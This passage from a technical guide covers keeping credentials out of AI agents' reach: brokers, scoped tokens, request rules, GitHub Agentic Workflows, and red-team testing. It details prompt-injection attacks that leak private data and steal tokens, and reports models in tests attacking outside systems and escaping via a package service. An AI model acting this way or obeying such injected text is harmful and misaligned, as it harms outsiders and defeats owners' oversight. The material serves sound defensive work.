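The ranking is more believable than the numbers. Excessive permissions and prompt injection remain the largest threats because a vault doesn't narrow what a token permits or change what the model decides to do. The drop from 25 to 4 for pasted secrets looks optimistic because a vault can't stop a user from pasting a key into the chat. The lower number depends on people using connectors instead, and the paper recommends separate software to detect and block pasted keys.

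### Requests a broker can't easily handle

Most web traffic is encrypted between the program that sends it and the service that receives it, so a broker in the middle can't find a placeholder. The broker has to decrypt the traffic, replace the placeholder with the secret and encrypt the traffic again for the service, which requires the sandbox to trust a certificate the broker issues. If the owner hasn't set up NVIDIA's proxy to decrypt a service's traffic, the placeholder goes out unchanged and the request fails, but the secret stays safe.

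A broker that decrypts traffic can read all of it, including customers' messages and private code. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) examines one kind of broker, the router, which adds a provider's key to requests for a language model. The router can read the complete exchange, and the agent can't tell whether the router has altered the model's reply. The router's operator could change a tool call to make a coding agent run a command of the operator's choice with the developer's permissions. Anyone who uses an outside company's broker has to trust it about as much as they trust the harness. An owner can reduce this exposure by decrypting only traffic that needs a credential and letting the sandbox contact other permitted services directly.

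Signed requests are harder to support. Services such as Amazon's cloud require a signature that the program calculates from the secret for each request, rather than the secret itself. A signature calculated from a placeholder is invalid, and a broker that only swaps text can't fix it. For these services, OpenAI advises keeping the credential in the customer's own application and giving the agent a tool that performs the operation there. 21st.dev's *Agents SDK*, documentation for another agent platform, directs users to ordinary environment variables, which puts the secret within the agent's reach again. A broker could also do the signing itself, but its makers would have to add support for each service's method.

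Anthropic's *How agent identity works*, about an agent that works in Slack channels, explains that the agent's proxy carries only web traffic, so it can't carry SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote computer, or a database's own protocol. Sometimes the same service is also available over the web. Managed Agents, for example, accepts web addresses for GitHub projects but not SSH ones. For a database, the owner can run a small program outside the sandbox that holds the password and accepts queries from the agent. That program can also decide which queries to allow.

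SSH has long had a helper program, ssh-agent, that keeps the private key and signs login requests for other programs. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes extending this idea to agents' credentials in general. Ganesan argues that a secret in a vault is still a bearer token, so a thief who gets it can use it from anywhere. In the proposed design, secure hardware creates a separate key for each service and signs the agent's login requests without releasing the key. The software that launches the agent takes the destination from the live connection, so the model can't obtain a signature for one service and use it at another.

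Ganesan hasn't built the full system, and many services would have to support it. For those that don't, it would fall back on a broker with ordinary tokens. Malicious code running under the user's account could ask the hardware for a signature. The design refuses requests from programs it didn't launch, but some operating systems can't reliably show which program is asking. The design therefore also requires a person to approve high-risk actions.

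### Guarding the broker

A broker is a valuable target because it holds many secrets in one place, and an intruder who gets in can compromise every run that uses it. Kenney and colleagues point to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, which detected unauthorised access to its customers' stored secrets in 2024 and told affected users to replace them. Without a broker, though, attackers can look for copies of keys on every developer's laptop and in every sandbox. A broker is also easier to defend than an agent because it is a fixed program that runs no commands chosen by a model.

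Infisical recommends running the broker on a separate machine from the agent, because containers on one machine share an operating system kernel, and a single kernel flaw could let the agent break out and read the broker's secrets. In *Caging the Agents*, the proxy container runs alongside each agent, which isolates the secrets less, although each proxy needs only the keys for its own agent. Infisical also recommends keeping the broker close to the agent on the network, because an agent may make hundreds of requests in a row and the delays add up. For its Slack agent, Anthropic keeps the secrets in a separate store, and the proxy fetches one only when a request needs it.

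Vaults differ in what happens when an owner replaces a stolen key. In Anthropic's vaults, running sessions pick up the new value without a restart. In OpenAI's, an existing sandbox keeps the old credential, so the owner has to start a new session to use the replacement. Deleting a credential from OpenAI's vault doesn't cancel it at the issuing service or stop a running session, so the owner has to do both separately.

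### How to tell whether a product hides the key

Some products that promise to protect keys may still put them in the agent's environment. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* (2026) says that agent code never handles the real keys, but also that the agent receives credentials as environment variables. NVIDIA's technical documentation explains that those variables hold only placeholders, which a buyer couldn't tell from the marketing page alone.

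LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes a GitHub connector that puts the token in an environment variable but not in the conversation's saved state. As described, a command in the sandbox could still print the token. A secret that is encrypted or stored in a vault may be exposed in the same way. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that agent-generated code can read a stored secret once something places it in the environment.

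The simplest way to check that a credential is out of the agent's reach is to look inside the sandbox during a run. ZenML's tutorial has the reader list the environment variables of the agent's container and search for the token's name, which finds nothing. In a product that uses placeholders, that search would misleadingly find the variable even though its value is fake. It is safer to store an invented secret with a distinctive value in the product, start a run, and search the sandbox's environment and files for that value, including the home folder and the project's git settings, where setup scripts tend to leave copies.

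The sandbox may still hold a key that the platform needs to operate. When a customer runs the sandbox for OpenAI's agents, the program inside it needs a key to connect to OpenAI, and agent-generated code can read that key. OpenAI limits the key to connecting environments, so a thief couldn't use it for anything else in the customer's account, but keys like this still belong in the inventory of credentials.

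## Limiting what an agent can do without seeing a secret

Suppose the bug-labelling agent now works through a credential broker, so nobody can steal its tracker token. A stranger's report can still make it do harm in three ways. The agent can send harmful requests that the broker will authenticate, such as closing every open report. It can leak private text by copying it into a public comment on the tracker, which the owner allows it to reach. If it has open internet access, it can also attack other people's computers, which requires none of the owner's credentials. Owners can limit all of this, but every limit removes something the agent might have used for its job.

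### Narrower and shorter-lived tokens

The owner can start by limiting the token itself. If the token only allows reading reports and setting labels in one project, the tracker refuses any request to close a report or change the code. That protection doesn't depend on the model, the harness or the broker. But the owner has to know in advance what the job needs, and the service has to offer a token that narrow, which Railway did not in the PocketOS case.

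An agent with a narrow token can still misuse the access the token grants. The labelling agent, for example, could put a wrong label on every report in the project. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that OAuth 2.1, a common standard for giving programs limited access, doesn't prevent the confused-deputy problem that Hardy described.

Stronger kinds of token leave this gap open. Some work only for a holder who also controls a particular key, which makes a stolen copy harder to reuse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that such tokens don't prove that the model chose a tool for an authorised purpose, and concludes that no type of credential is enough alone. Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, similarly argues that a user giving an agent authority doesn't establish that a particular request complies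 with the policy. The paper's proof of concept uses cryptography to show that a request complies, though someone still has to write a good policy.

Short-lived tokens protect better against theft than against misuse. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that tokens that expire automatically shorten the period of exposure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that attackers stole one of its keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. An expiry date stops a stolen key from working even if nobody notices the theft, and a spending limit caps the loss in the meantime. But a harmful request takes only seconds, so a token that lasts five minutes gives a manipulated agent plenty of time to make one. Long jobs also need a program that issues new tokens as the old ones expire. That program holds a longer-lived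 credential, so it belongs outside the sandbox too.

### Rules on each request

Every authenticated request passes through the broker, so the broker can refuse some requests that the token would allow. For the run that handles report 512, the owner might write these rules:

```
allow   read any report in this project
allow   read this project's source code
allow   set the label of report 512, if the label is on the list
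refuse  everything else
```

As in the scripted workflow, the report number has to come from the tracker. With these rules, the most damage the agent can do to the tracker is to put one wrong label on one report, the same as the scripted workflow. It can still search for duplicates and look through the code before it chooses a label. On the services its broker covers, a free-form agent can therefore have almost as small a blast radius as a script, provided somebody can say in advance which changes the job may make.

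*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that applies such rules from a separate machine. It first checks whether the user behind the request has a role that permits the tool, and by default it refuses any tool the policy doesn't list. It then applies rules on file paths, web addresses and recipients, and finally limits the rate of calls. The address rules are needed because an agent could use a permitted web-fetching tool to send data out. If the list of permitted addresses is empty, the gateway refuses the fetch even when the user has the right to fetch web pages. An attacker who takes over the agent's machine can't rewrite the rules or forge an approval, because the rules and keys aren't stored there.

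Somebody has to write and maintain these rules for every service. Some services accept all operations at a single address and name the operation in the body of the request, so a rule on addresses can't allow reading while blocking deletion. Rules on content are the weakest, because no scanner can reliably detect a confidential plan that the agent has paraphrased in a comment. Removing one part of the lethal trifecta is a safer way to prevent leaks.

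### Sealed permissions in CapSeal

A broker can also take over more of the work of making the request. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a prototype in which the agent never writes a complete authenticated request. Instead, it asks for permission to perform one kind of operation and then supplies only the content. A web request goes through six steps:

1. The agent opens a session, which the broker ties to the program that connected to it.
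2. The agent asks for a permission. It names the secret it needs without seeing its value, and states the method, host, path and form of the content.
3. The broker's policy grants the permission, refuses it or asks for further approval.
4. If the policy grants it, the agent receives a handle. The handle works only in that session, expires after a set time and allows a limited number of calls.
5. The agent sends its content with the handle. The broker checks that the message is new, that the handle is still valid and that the content has the permitted form. Then it adds the secret and sends the request.
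6. The broker removes credentials from the reply and records the event in a log that reveals tampering.

The handle is close to what Hardy proposed for the compiler, since it both identifies an operation and grants the right to perform it. The broker also rejects login headers that the agent supplies. Otherwise, an attacker could inject an instruction containing their own key for a permitted service, and the agent could upload private files to the attacker's account without breaking any rule about destinations.

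CapSeal also covers SSH, which many brokers can't handle. The broker runs the remote command itself and returns the output, so the agent never gets a login it could use for something else. A permission specifies the computer, the user and the start of the command, and limits the number of arguments and the size of the output (in one example, to three arguments and 2,048 bytes). The broker also checks the remote computer's key against a stored one, so another machine can't impersonate it. Teams that pass their SSH logins through to other programs would have to change how they work.

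The agent proposes the scope of each permission, so the protection is only as good as the policy for approving it. If the policy allows any request that fits a broad pattern, a manipulated agent can ask for the broadest permission that fits. The broker also runs on the agent's machine, and the design assumes the attacker doesn't have administrator rights there.

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines that gave the agent the secret directly. The comparison used fixed prompts that asked for harmless work, the secret itself, or an action outside the permitted scope.

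| Test | Both baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Web service key appeared in the agent's output | 100% | 0% |
| SSH secret appeared in the agent's output | 0% | 0% |
| Action outside the scope succeeded, web or SSH | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless task completed, web or SSH | 100% | 100% |

The systems differ only in the first row, and CapSeal's zero there follows almost directly from its design, because an agent can't print a key it never had. The third row can't show whether CapSeal's rules prevent misuse, because no out-of-scope action succeeded under the baselines either. The confidence interval for each zero in that row runs up to 3.7%, which fits about 100 attempts per cell, and the prompts did not adapt to failures as an attacker would. The case that CapSeal limits misuse therefore rests on its design rather than on the experiment.

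The speed test was more informative. In 500 trials per system against local servers, CapSeal added a median of 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command. A model usually takes seconds to choose its next action, so users wouldn't notice the delay. The main drawback of such rules is the time people spend writing them.

### Caps, staged writes and approval

Some actions, such as posting comments or paying small refunds, do little harm unless an agent repeats them many times. Owners can cap how many of these actions a run performs or how much money it spends. A cap doesn't protect against an action that is disastrous the first time, since a limit of one deletion per run still lets the agent delete a database.

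The period a cap covers matters as much as the number. If anyone can start the labelling agent by filing a report, a cap of one comment per run lets someone who files 200 reports trigger 200 comments. A daily cap across all runs would stop that, but a stranger could then use up the day's allowance and halt legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* avoids one version of this problem by not counting calls that the rules reject, so an attacker can't use them to exhaust the allowance.

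With staged writes, the checking program can look at all of a run's proposed changes together, so it can stop a run that proposes closing 300 reports even if each closure would pass on its own. But the agent doesn't find out whether a change worked, so staging is a poor fit for jobs where each step depends on the result of the last, such as repairing a running server.

Unlike fixed rules, a person can judge whether an action makes sense. In Ganesan's proposed design, a person signs a mandate that sets out what the agent may do, and also approves individual high-risk actions, from another device if necessary. A record then ties each action to the credential and to the person who authorised it.

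People can't approve every action. If a maintainer has to approve every label, checking the agent's choice takes about as long as choosing the label, so the agent saves little time. The maintainer is then likely to start approving without reading, which would let an attacker's request through. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" because repeated prompts are tiresome, but each use of it removes a check. Approval works best for actions that are rare and hard to undo. For a payment, the approval screen should show the recipient and amount from the actual request, since a manipulated agent can write a misleading description of it. For deletions, a delay like the one Railway introduced gives the owner time to notice a mistake without requiring approval.

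### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub has combined most of these limits in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a service launched in 2026 that runs a free-form agent inside a scripted workflow. A person describes the job in a text file, and GitHub's compiler turns the file into a regular GitHub Actions script. The script sets what starts the run, what the agent may read and which changes can result, but the agent chooses its own steps within those limits. GitHub designed the service on the assumption that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will abuse the channels it is allowed to use.

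The protection has three layers, and each limits the damage if the one above it fails. The lowest is the virtual machine and its containers, which keep the parts of the system apart even if an attacker can run any code inside the agent's container. The configuration layer above it controls which parts start, what they can connect to and which tokens each receives. The planning layer at the top divides the run into stages and controls what each stage may pass to the next.

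For the labelling job, a run would go like this:

1. A new report starts the script.
2. The agent starts in a container that holds no secrets. It can use the machine's compilers and other tools through a read-only view of the machine's files, with some folders blanked out. This spares it from downloading the tools, which would require more openings in the firewall.
3. The agent reads the project through a read-only GitHub tool. A filter can remove content from people the project doesn't trust.
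4. The agent chooses a label and calls a tool that only records the choice.
5. After the agent exits, a second model looks for signs of an attack in the recorded changes.
6. Ordinary software checks that each change is of a permitted type and within its cap, and removes secrets and unwanted content such as web addresses.
7. A separate job, which has permission to write, makes the change.

Throughout the run, the firewall logs connections, the proxy logs requests to the model, and the gateway logs tool calls. If something goes wrong, the owner can reconstruct what the agent did.

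GitHub's security post gives the example of capping an agent at three pull requests (proposed code changes) per run. The current documentation, *Safe Outputs*, lists a default of one, which owners can change. By default, a run can also create one issue, post one comment and make five calls that add labels. The default for closing pull requests is higher, at ten per run, once the owner permits that operation. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* explains that caps on high-risk operations prevent exponential growth, which could occur if agents kept starting other agents.

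The documentation also shows that staging can be awkward. When the agent asks for a new issue, the system returns an identifier that confirms only that it has recorded the request. To comment on that issue in the same run, the agent has to use a temporary name, which the system later replaces with the real number. The agent can mark one change as dependent on another so that the system skips the dependent change if the other fails, but the system doesn't undo changes that have already succeeded.

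Depending on the settings, the system may publish staged text or even merge staged code without a person looking at it first. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* defines a preview mode that simulates the changes without making them, so an owner can review them beforehand.

The second model in step 5 is the least dependable check, because it reads text influenced by an attacker and so may be open to the same manipulation as the agent. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, it is by default the same AI engine that ran the job. It reads the proposed changes and the job's description, and checks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds any, or if the check itself fails, the system applies none of the changes. Owners can add conventional scanners or use them instead of the model.

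The filter in step 3 sorts content by how much the project trusts it. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, ranks code that maintainers have merged highest, followed by content from owners, members and collaborators, then other contributors, then anonymous users and newcomers with no history. The filter always excludes content from blocked users. The owner sets a minimum level, and the agent sees nothing below it. A code-review agent can work from merged code alone, but a labelling agent has to read reports from outsiders. GitHub Next suggests that a labelling agent might accept reports from contributors and exclude those from anonymous newcomers, which then go unlabelled unless a maintainer endorses them with a label or an emoji reaction.

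GitHub Next acknowledges two gaps. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter accepts whatever the attacker posts. The system also tracks which private project a piece of data came from but doesn't yet stop the agent from publishing it elsewhere. CaMeL labels data with who may read it to prevent that kind of leak.

In *GitLost* (6 July 2026), Levi demonstrated such a leak for the security company Noma. The test workflow could read other projects in the same organisation, including private ones, and post a comment. In a public project, an outsider filed an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive and asked about a file in a private project. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but a small change of wording got past them.

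The attacker stole no credential. The workflow was allowed to post one comment, and the leaked text was an ordinary project description that contained nothing for a secret scanner to flag. The leak depended on the workflow's access to private projects, which it did not need to answer questions in a public one. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that Noma saw no way to fix the flaw in code and had proposed a documentation warning that GitHub had not added. But owners can avoid the problem by limiting each workflow to one project.

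### The dispute over narrow tokens

GitLost is relevant to a disagreement about whether to rely on narrow tokens. Anthropic's engineers moved credentials out of the sandbox in Managed Agents because a narrow token "encodes an assumption" about what Claude can't do with it. But GitHub notes that a manipulated agent without secrets can still do harm, and Kenney and colleagues rated excessive permissions as the largest threat left after adding their vault.

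The labelling agent shows what each measure does:

| | Token in the sandbox | Token in a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Token for the whole account | A thief can change any project, from anywhere, until someone cancels the token | The agent can change any project until the run ends |
| Token for labels in one project | A thief can mislabel reports, from anywhere, until the token expires | The agent can mislabel reports until the run ends |

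Lower rows in the table reduce what an attacker can do, and columns further to the right reduce where and for how long they can do it, so neither kind of limit replaces the other.

Anthropic's claim is partly right. When a service refuses an operation, the refusal doesn't depend on how capable the model is, so a better model can't use a labels-only token to change code unless the service has a flaw. But the owner still assumes that the remaining permissions are harmless. At Cline, the sorting job's token couldn't change the code, but the job could write to a cache that the release job used. In GitLost, reading and commenting were each reasonable permissions, and the harm came from combining them. More capable models will probably find more such combinations. Separation also depends on the model being unable to break out of its sandbox or into the broker.

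Keeping a secret from the agent limits misuse somewhat, even when the token is broad. The agent can misuse the token only during the run, and every request goes through one program, the broker, which can log or refuse it. But if the broker's only rule is a list of allowed hosts, the agent can do almost anything during the run that someone who stole the token could do.

Anthropic's design uses both measures. A manipulated agent could still upload harmful code to the project it works on, but separate tokens for each project protect the customer's other projects. Anthropic runs agents for other companies and can't choose how broad their tokens for other services are, which may explain why it stresses the part it controls. An owner who controls both should narrow the token first when the service allows it, because a narrow token limits the damage from both theft and misuse.

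### Other people's systems on an open network

Limits on the owner's credentials don't protect strangers, because an agent with open internet access can try weak passwords on someone else's server or publish harmful software without using anything from the owner's vault. Three organisations reported in the summer of 2026 that models had attacked outside systems in this way during security tests. The models had been asked to break into simulated targets, with some or all of their usual safeguards off, so the tests don't indicate how often an ordinary office agent would do this. They do show that with an open network, the worst case includes attacks on outside systems.

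Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 reviewed test runs, Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. The test machines had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, but the models could still enter other organisations' systems, mostly through simple weaknesses such as weak passwords. In one case, a model published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model obtained credentials from a security company that it hadn't targeted.

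Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident that the first search had missed. It also withdrew the earlier explanation that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation, and concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite strong evidence against it. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. Telling a model that it is offline does not stop it from using a working internet connection.

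The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately opened the network so that its agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one test. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's own systems, and AISI found no resulting harm to outsiders. AISI now requires a justification before any test gets internet access.

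Closing the network would have prevented these attacks, but an agent without internet access can't look up documentation or install software. Owners therefore tend to permit a few destinations, and each one needs the same scrutiny as a credential. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes test environments that had no direct internet access but could reach an internal service for installing software packages, which was connected to the internet. The models exploited flaws in that service to send requests outside, then broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. A package service that holds approved copies and has no outside connection would close this route, but someone would have to add each new package before an agent could use it.

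## Testing whether the separation holds

Claude models entered three organisations' systems from test machines that the testers believed were offline. One attempt to load an outside web page from those machines would have revealed the mistake. Credential separation can also fail unnoticed, for example if a setup script leaves a copy of a key behind or a broker rule covers an address it shouldn't. The system's owner can look for such mistakes by attacking a copy of the system that holds only harmless secrets.

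### A test procedure

The copy should have the same harness, settings and kind of machine as the real system, but use a test project and test accounts that contain nothing valuable. The owner also needs an ordinary account with no rights in the project, like one a stranger would have.

The owner first plants canary tokens, which are random values that look like credentials and exist nowhere else. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes them as hidden values that an honest agent has no reason to see, so an agent that reproduces one has reached a place it should not have reached. Chen and colleagues, in their study of agent skills, put fake credentials in environment variables, configuration files and the settings that a skill asked for. Each skill had its own mark, so they could trace a leak to the skill and the run. For the labelling agent, separate tokens could go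 in the harness's environment, the home folder, the git settings and a file in a private project. The token in the private file would reveal a leak like GitLost, where the attacker got private text without any credential.

The vault needs a working credential for a test account, because the tracker would reject an invented one. The credential's own text serves as its mark.

Next, the owner sends requests from inside the sandbox and compares the results with a list made beforehand. For the broker rules on report 512, the list might be:

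| Request from inside the sandbox | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Read report 512 | Succeeds |
| Put a permitted label on report 512 | Succeeds |
| Put a permitted label on report 513 | Broker refuses |
| Close report 512 | Broker refuses |
| Post the placeholder as a comment | Broker refuses |
| Send the placeholder to a test server elsewhere | Firewall refuses, or the placeholder arrives unchanged |
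| Follow a redirect from the tracker to the test server | The real token never arrives |
| Ask the cloud provider for the machine's credentials | No reply |

The first two rows guard against a false pass, because a sandbox with no connection would pass the other six. The successful GitHub request served the same purpose for Kenney and colleagues.

A small program should send these requests instead of the model, because the model may decline or get a request wrong, and the test then won't show whether the broker would have stopped it. The broker and the tracker apply fixed rules, so one refusal is good evidence that they will refuse the same request again under the same settings. If two limits cover the same request, such as a narrow token and a broker rule, the owner has to switch one off to test the other.

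The owner also has to check why a request failed. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, set groups of agents to attack a mock service that held records. In one run the agents tried 90 times to export the records and failed every time, but all 90 attempts went to an address that didn't exist. Those failures were not evidence that the defence worked, whereas a refusal in the broker's log would have been.

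The owner then tries injections through every input that an outsider can write. For a bug tracker, these include the title, text and comments of a report, and the names of any attached files. Coding agents have many more inputs. In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) analysed 12 harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, and found 282 sources of text that an attacker could exploit. Harnesses collect text from memory files, skill descriptions, folder names and the notes that developers attach to code changes. Some attacks made the agent copy the injected text into a memory file, which the harness loaded again in later sessions.

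A test therefore has to include an ordinary session after a restart. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) checked whether a planted instruction survived a restart and influenced the next conversation on OpenClaw and two related platforms. They also tested malicious plugins, which are add-ons that run inside the harness. On the two platforms that load a skill's plugins, these attacks succeeded every time with all five models, because the plugin's code never passes through the model. For the same reason, testing with hostile text would not have found the problem.

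The test injections should have a visible, harmless goal, such as a particular wrong label. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) also used harmless goals in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, because a model that refuses an obviously harmful action may be recognising the harm without resisting the injection. Chen and colleagues flagged a skill if it leaked in at least two of its three normal runs, but under attack a single leak was enough. An owner can likewise treat one successful injection as a failed test, since an attacker needs only one.

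After the runs, the owner searches for the marks everywhere the agent or its software can write. Niu and colleagues searched nine places, including the agent's reply, outgoing messages, memory files and the harness's log. All three platforms hid known credentials on the screen but wrote them in full to the log. A search for the exact text can miss a leak, because an attacker may ask for the secret encoded or a piece at a time, as *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) assumes, so the search should also cover common encodings and fragments of each mark. In the network records, the vault's credential should appear only in requests from the broker to the tracker.

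Finally, the owner rehearses an emergency by cancelling the agent's credential mid-run. The owner should measure how long the agent's requests keep succeeding, and check that other users are unaffected and that the replacement credential works. In a cloud test by Ghifiardi, an attacker's login to a decoy service triggered an alert, and a gateway then blocked that client. The first refusal came within 303 milliseconds of the login, although the attacker still held a valid token, and a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. This is one observation on a small test system, but a rehearsal can take the same measurements. A rehearsal at Cline could have exposed the npm token that still worked after the team thought they had cancelled it.

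Some owners leave a marked key in the real system as bait and treat any use of it as an alarm. Ghifiardi had a small model try to export records from a service in 60 sessions. The model succeeded in all 20 sessions where the service leaked its key and in none of the 20 where the leak was closed. In the other 20, a bait key sat where the leak had been, and the model again never succeeded. The bait therefore stopped no more exports than closing the leak did, but it let the gateway identify and cut off the attacker in 19 sessions. In a separate run, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key used the bait key instead and lost its access. The response to such an alarm should therefore be reversible, such as a 15-minute block.

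### GitInject

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested injections on the real GitHub. For each run, their software creates a temporary project, installs a real workflow, opens a pull request or issue containing the attack, waits for the workflow to finish, checks the outcome and deletes the project. Where possible, it checks what changed on GitHub, such as whether a token appeared in a comment, because an injection can't mislead that kind of check. For attacks that aimed to mislead a code reviewer, a model judged the outcome and the researchers read every verdict.

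Researchers tried eleven attack scenarios on five workflows built on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. In each workflow, a stranger's contribution could start the agent without anyone's approval. They tested 23 combinations of scenario and workflow, running each one five times with every model they tried on it. In 15 combinations the attack succeeded with at least one model, and every provider had at least one serious failure. Attacks succeeded in 5 of the 10 combinations aimed at stealing credentials, 5 of the 6 aimed at misleading a reviewer, 1 of the 3 aimed at discovering private information and all 4 aimed at running up the owner's bill. On GitHub, repeated runs of the same attack on the same model always had the same outcome.

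The most effective attacks used the file where a project's owner writes standing instructions for coding agents, called CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md depending on the product. Model providers train their models to give the developer's instructions more weight than text from a tool or web page, but the harness decides which rank each piece of text receives. When a workflow reviews a stranger's pull request, it first copies the proposed version of the project to the machine, including any instruction file the stranger has added or changed. The harness then loads that file as the owner's instructions before the agent reads anything else. *Bad Memory* (2026) points out that such files are especially risky because they enter the model's input without the agent having to decide they are relevant.

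A model that has learned to distrust strangers and obey owners will then obey the stranger, because the harness has presented the stranger's text as the owner's. The table shows how many attacks succeeded through each route, excluding the attack on the owner's bill.

| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
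| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Isbarov and colleagues also sent identical instructions by both routes. For example, an instruction to reveal the project's Gemini key failed in every run when it was in the pull request's description and succeeded in every run when it was in GEMINI.md. The Gemini result depends on a setting the researchers changed to give outsiders' pull requests access to the project's secrets, an option Google documents with a security warning.

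Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from Anthropic and OpenAI, resisted both routes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable of the Gemini models, followed the instruction file both times. Two such attacks per model are too few to establish a trend, and an owner shouldn't count on the next model to solve the problem.

The findings mostly held when the researchers varied the conditions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten rewordings of each of two attacks all succeeded when placed in the instruction file and all failed when placed in the description. The file attacks also worked in every run on GitLab and Hugging Face. However, stealing a token through the description worked all five times on Hugging Face, although the same attack had failed on GitHub and GitLab. A model's resistance to an attack on one platform is therefore weak evidence that it will resist that attack on another.

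### Why simulators missed the thefts

Testing on a real platform takes one to two minutes per run, so researchers often use simulators, which are programs that return invented results for each tool call. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators with the real outcomes of 69 attack channels, each consisting of one attack on one model doing one job. In reality, 14 of the attacks succeeded and 55 failed.

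| Simulator | Real successes it missed | Real failures it called successes | Overall agreement with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 8 of 55 (14.5%) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

The two simulators with the higher agreement detected none of the successful attacks. A program that always answered "the attack fails" would also have scored 79.7%, because that share of the attacks failed.

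The simulators missed the thefts because their imitation machines held no credentials. On a real GitHub machine, the standard component that copies the project leaves the job's token in a file, in an encoding anyone can reverse. A model that followed the injected instruction and read that file got a live token. In the simulator, the same model made the same request but received an empty reply, so the attack counted as a failure. AgentDojo also counted some attacks as successes that would have failed on a real machine, because it didn't reproduce the sandbox that hides some variables or the firewall that blocks outgoing traffic.

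Most tasks in this comparison were built around things that exist only on the real machine, so 71.4% is not AgentDojo's general error rate. The AgentDojo tests of CaMeL and its competitors are still useful for judging whether an injection can change an agent's actions, but they don't show what secrets the agent's machine holds.

The forum post *We cannot simulate AI security research* gives an older example of an attack that simulators missed. An injection makes the model write an image link that contains private data, and the user's program sends the data out when it loads the image. When researchers disclosed this attack in 2023, no benchmark was detailed enough to capture it.

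Testing on a real platform can also mislead if the tester uses the wrong account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested an attack in which a failing test's error message would make a repair agent move a release tag to unreviewed code. The attack worked five times out of five from the project owner's account. From an outsider's account, the workflow never started because GitHub leaves out information the workflow needs. The researchers then dropped the attack.

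Simulation is still useful for preparing attacks. GitInject has an offline mode that rebuilds the prompt the agent would receive and tests an attack directly on the model in under five seconds. The researchers use this mode to refine the attack's wording, then confirm the result on GitHub.

### What the countermeasures cost

Isbarov and colleagues then measured how well different settings protect workflows that review pull requests. They ran five harmless review tasks and the nine attacks that arrive through a pull request, each five times under every setting.

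| Countermeasure | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't leave the token on the machine | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Remove the agent's shell commands | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Delete Markdown files, including instruction files, before the agent starts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Run only for authors on a trusted list | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
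| First three measures together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| First three measures and the trusted list | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

For the change in the second row, the owner adds one line, `persist-credentials: false`, to the step that copies the project, so the token never reaches the file that the attacks read. This stopped three attacks without affecting the harmless tasks, and the researchers recommend it for every project that uses this component, with or without an AI agent. It didn't protect the Gemini key, which the harness held in its own process. Removing the shell commands protected the key, but one harmless task needed them.

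Four of the nine attacks targeted the model's judgement and needed no credential. In one, the pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw and an instruction file saying that a separate team reviews such code. Claude followed the file and reported only minor issues, although it found the flaw when the file was absent. Neither hiding the token nor removing the shell affected these attacks. Deleting the Markdown files stopped three of them, but not the fourth, which came through the pull request's description. An agent that could only comment couldn't merge the flawed code, but its misleading review could still persuade a person to merge it.

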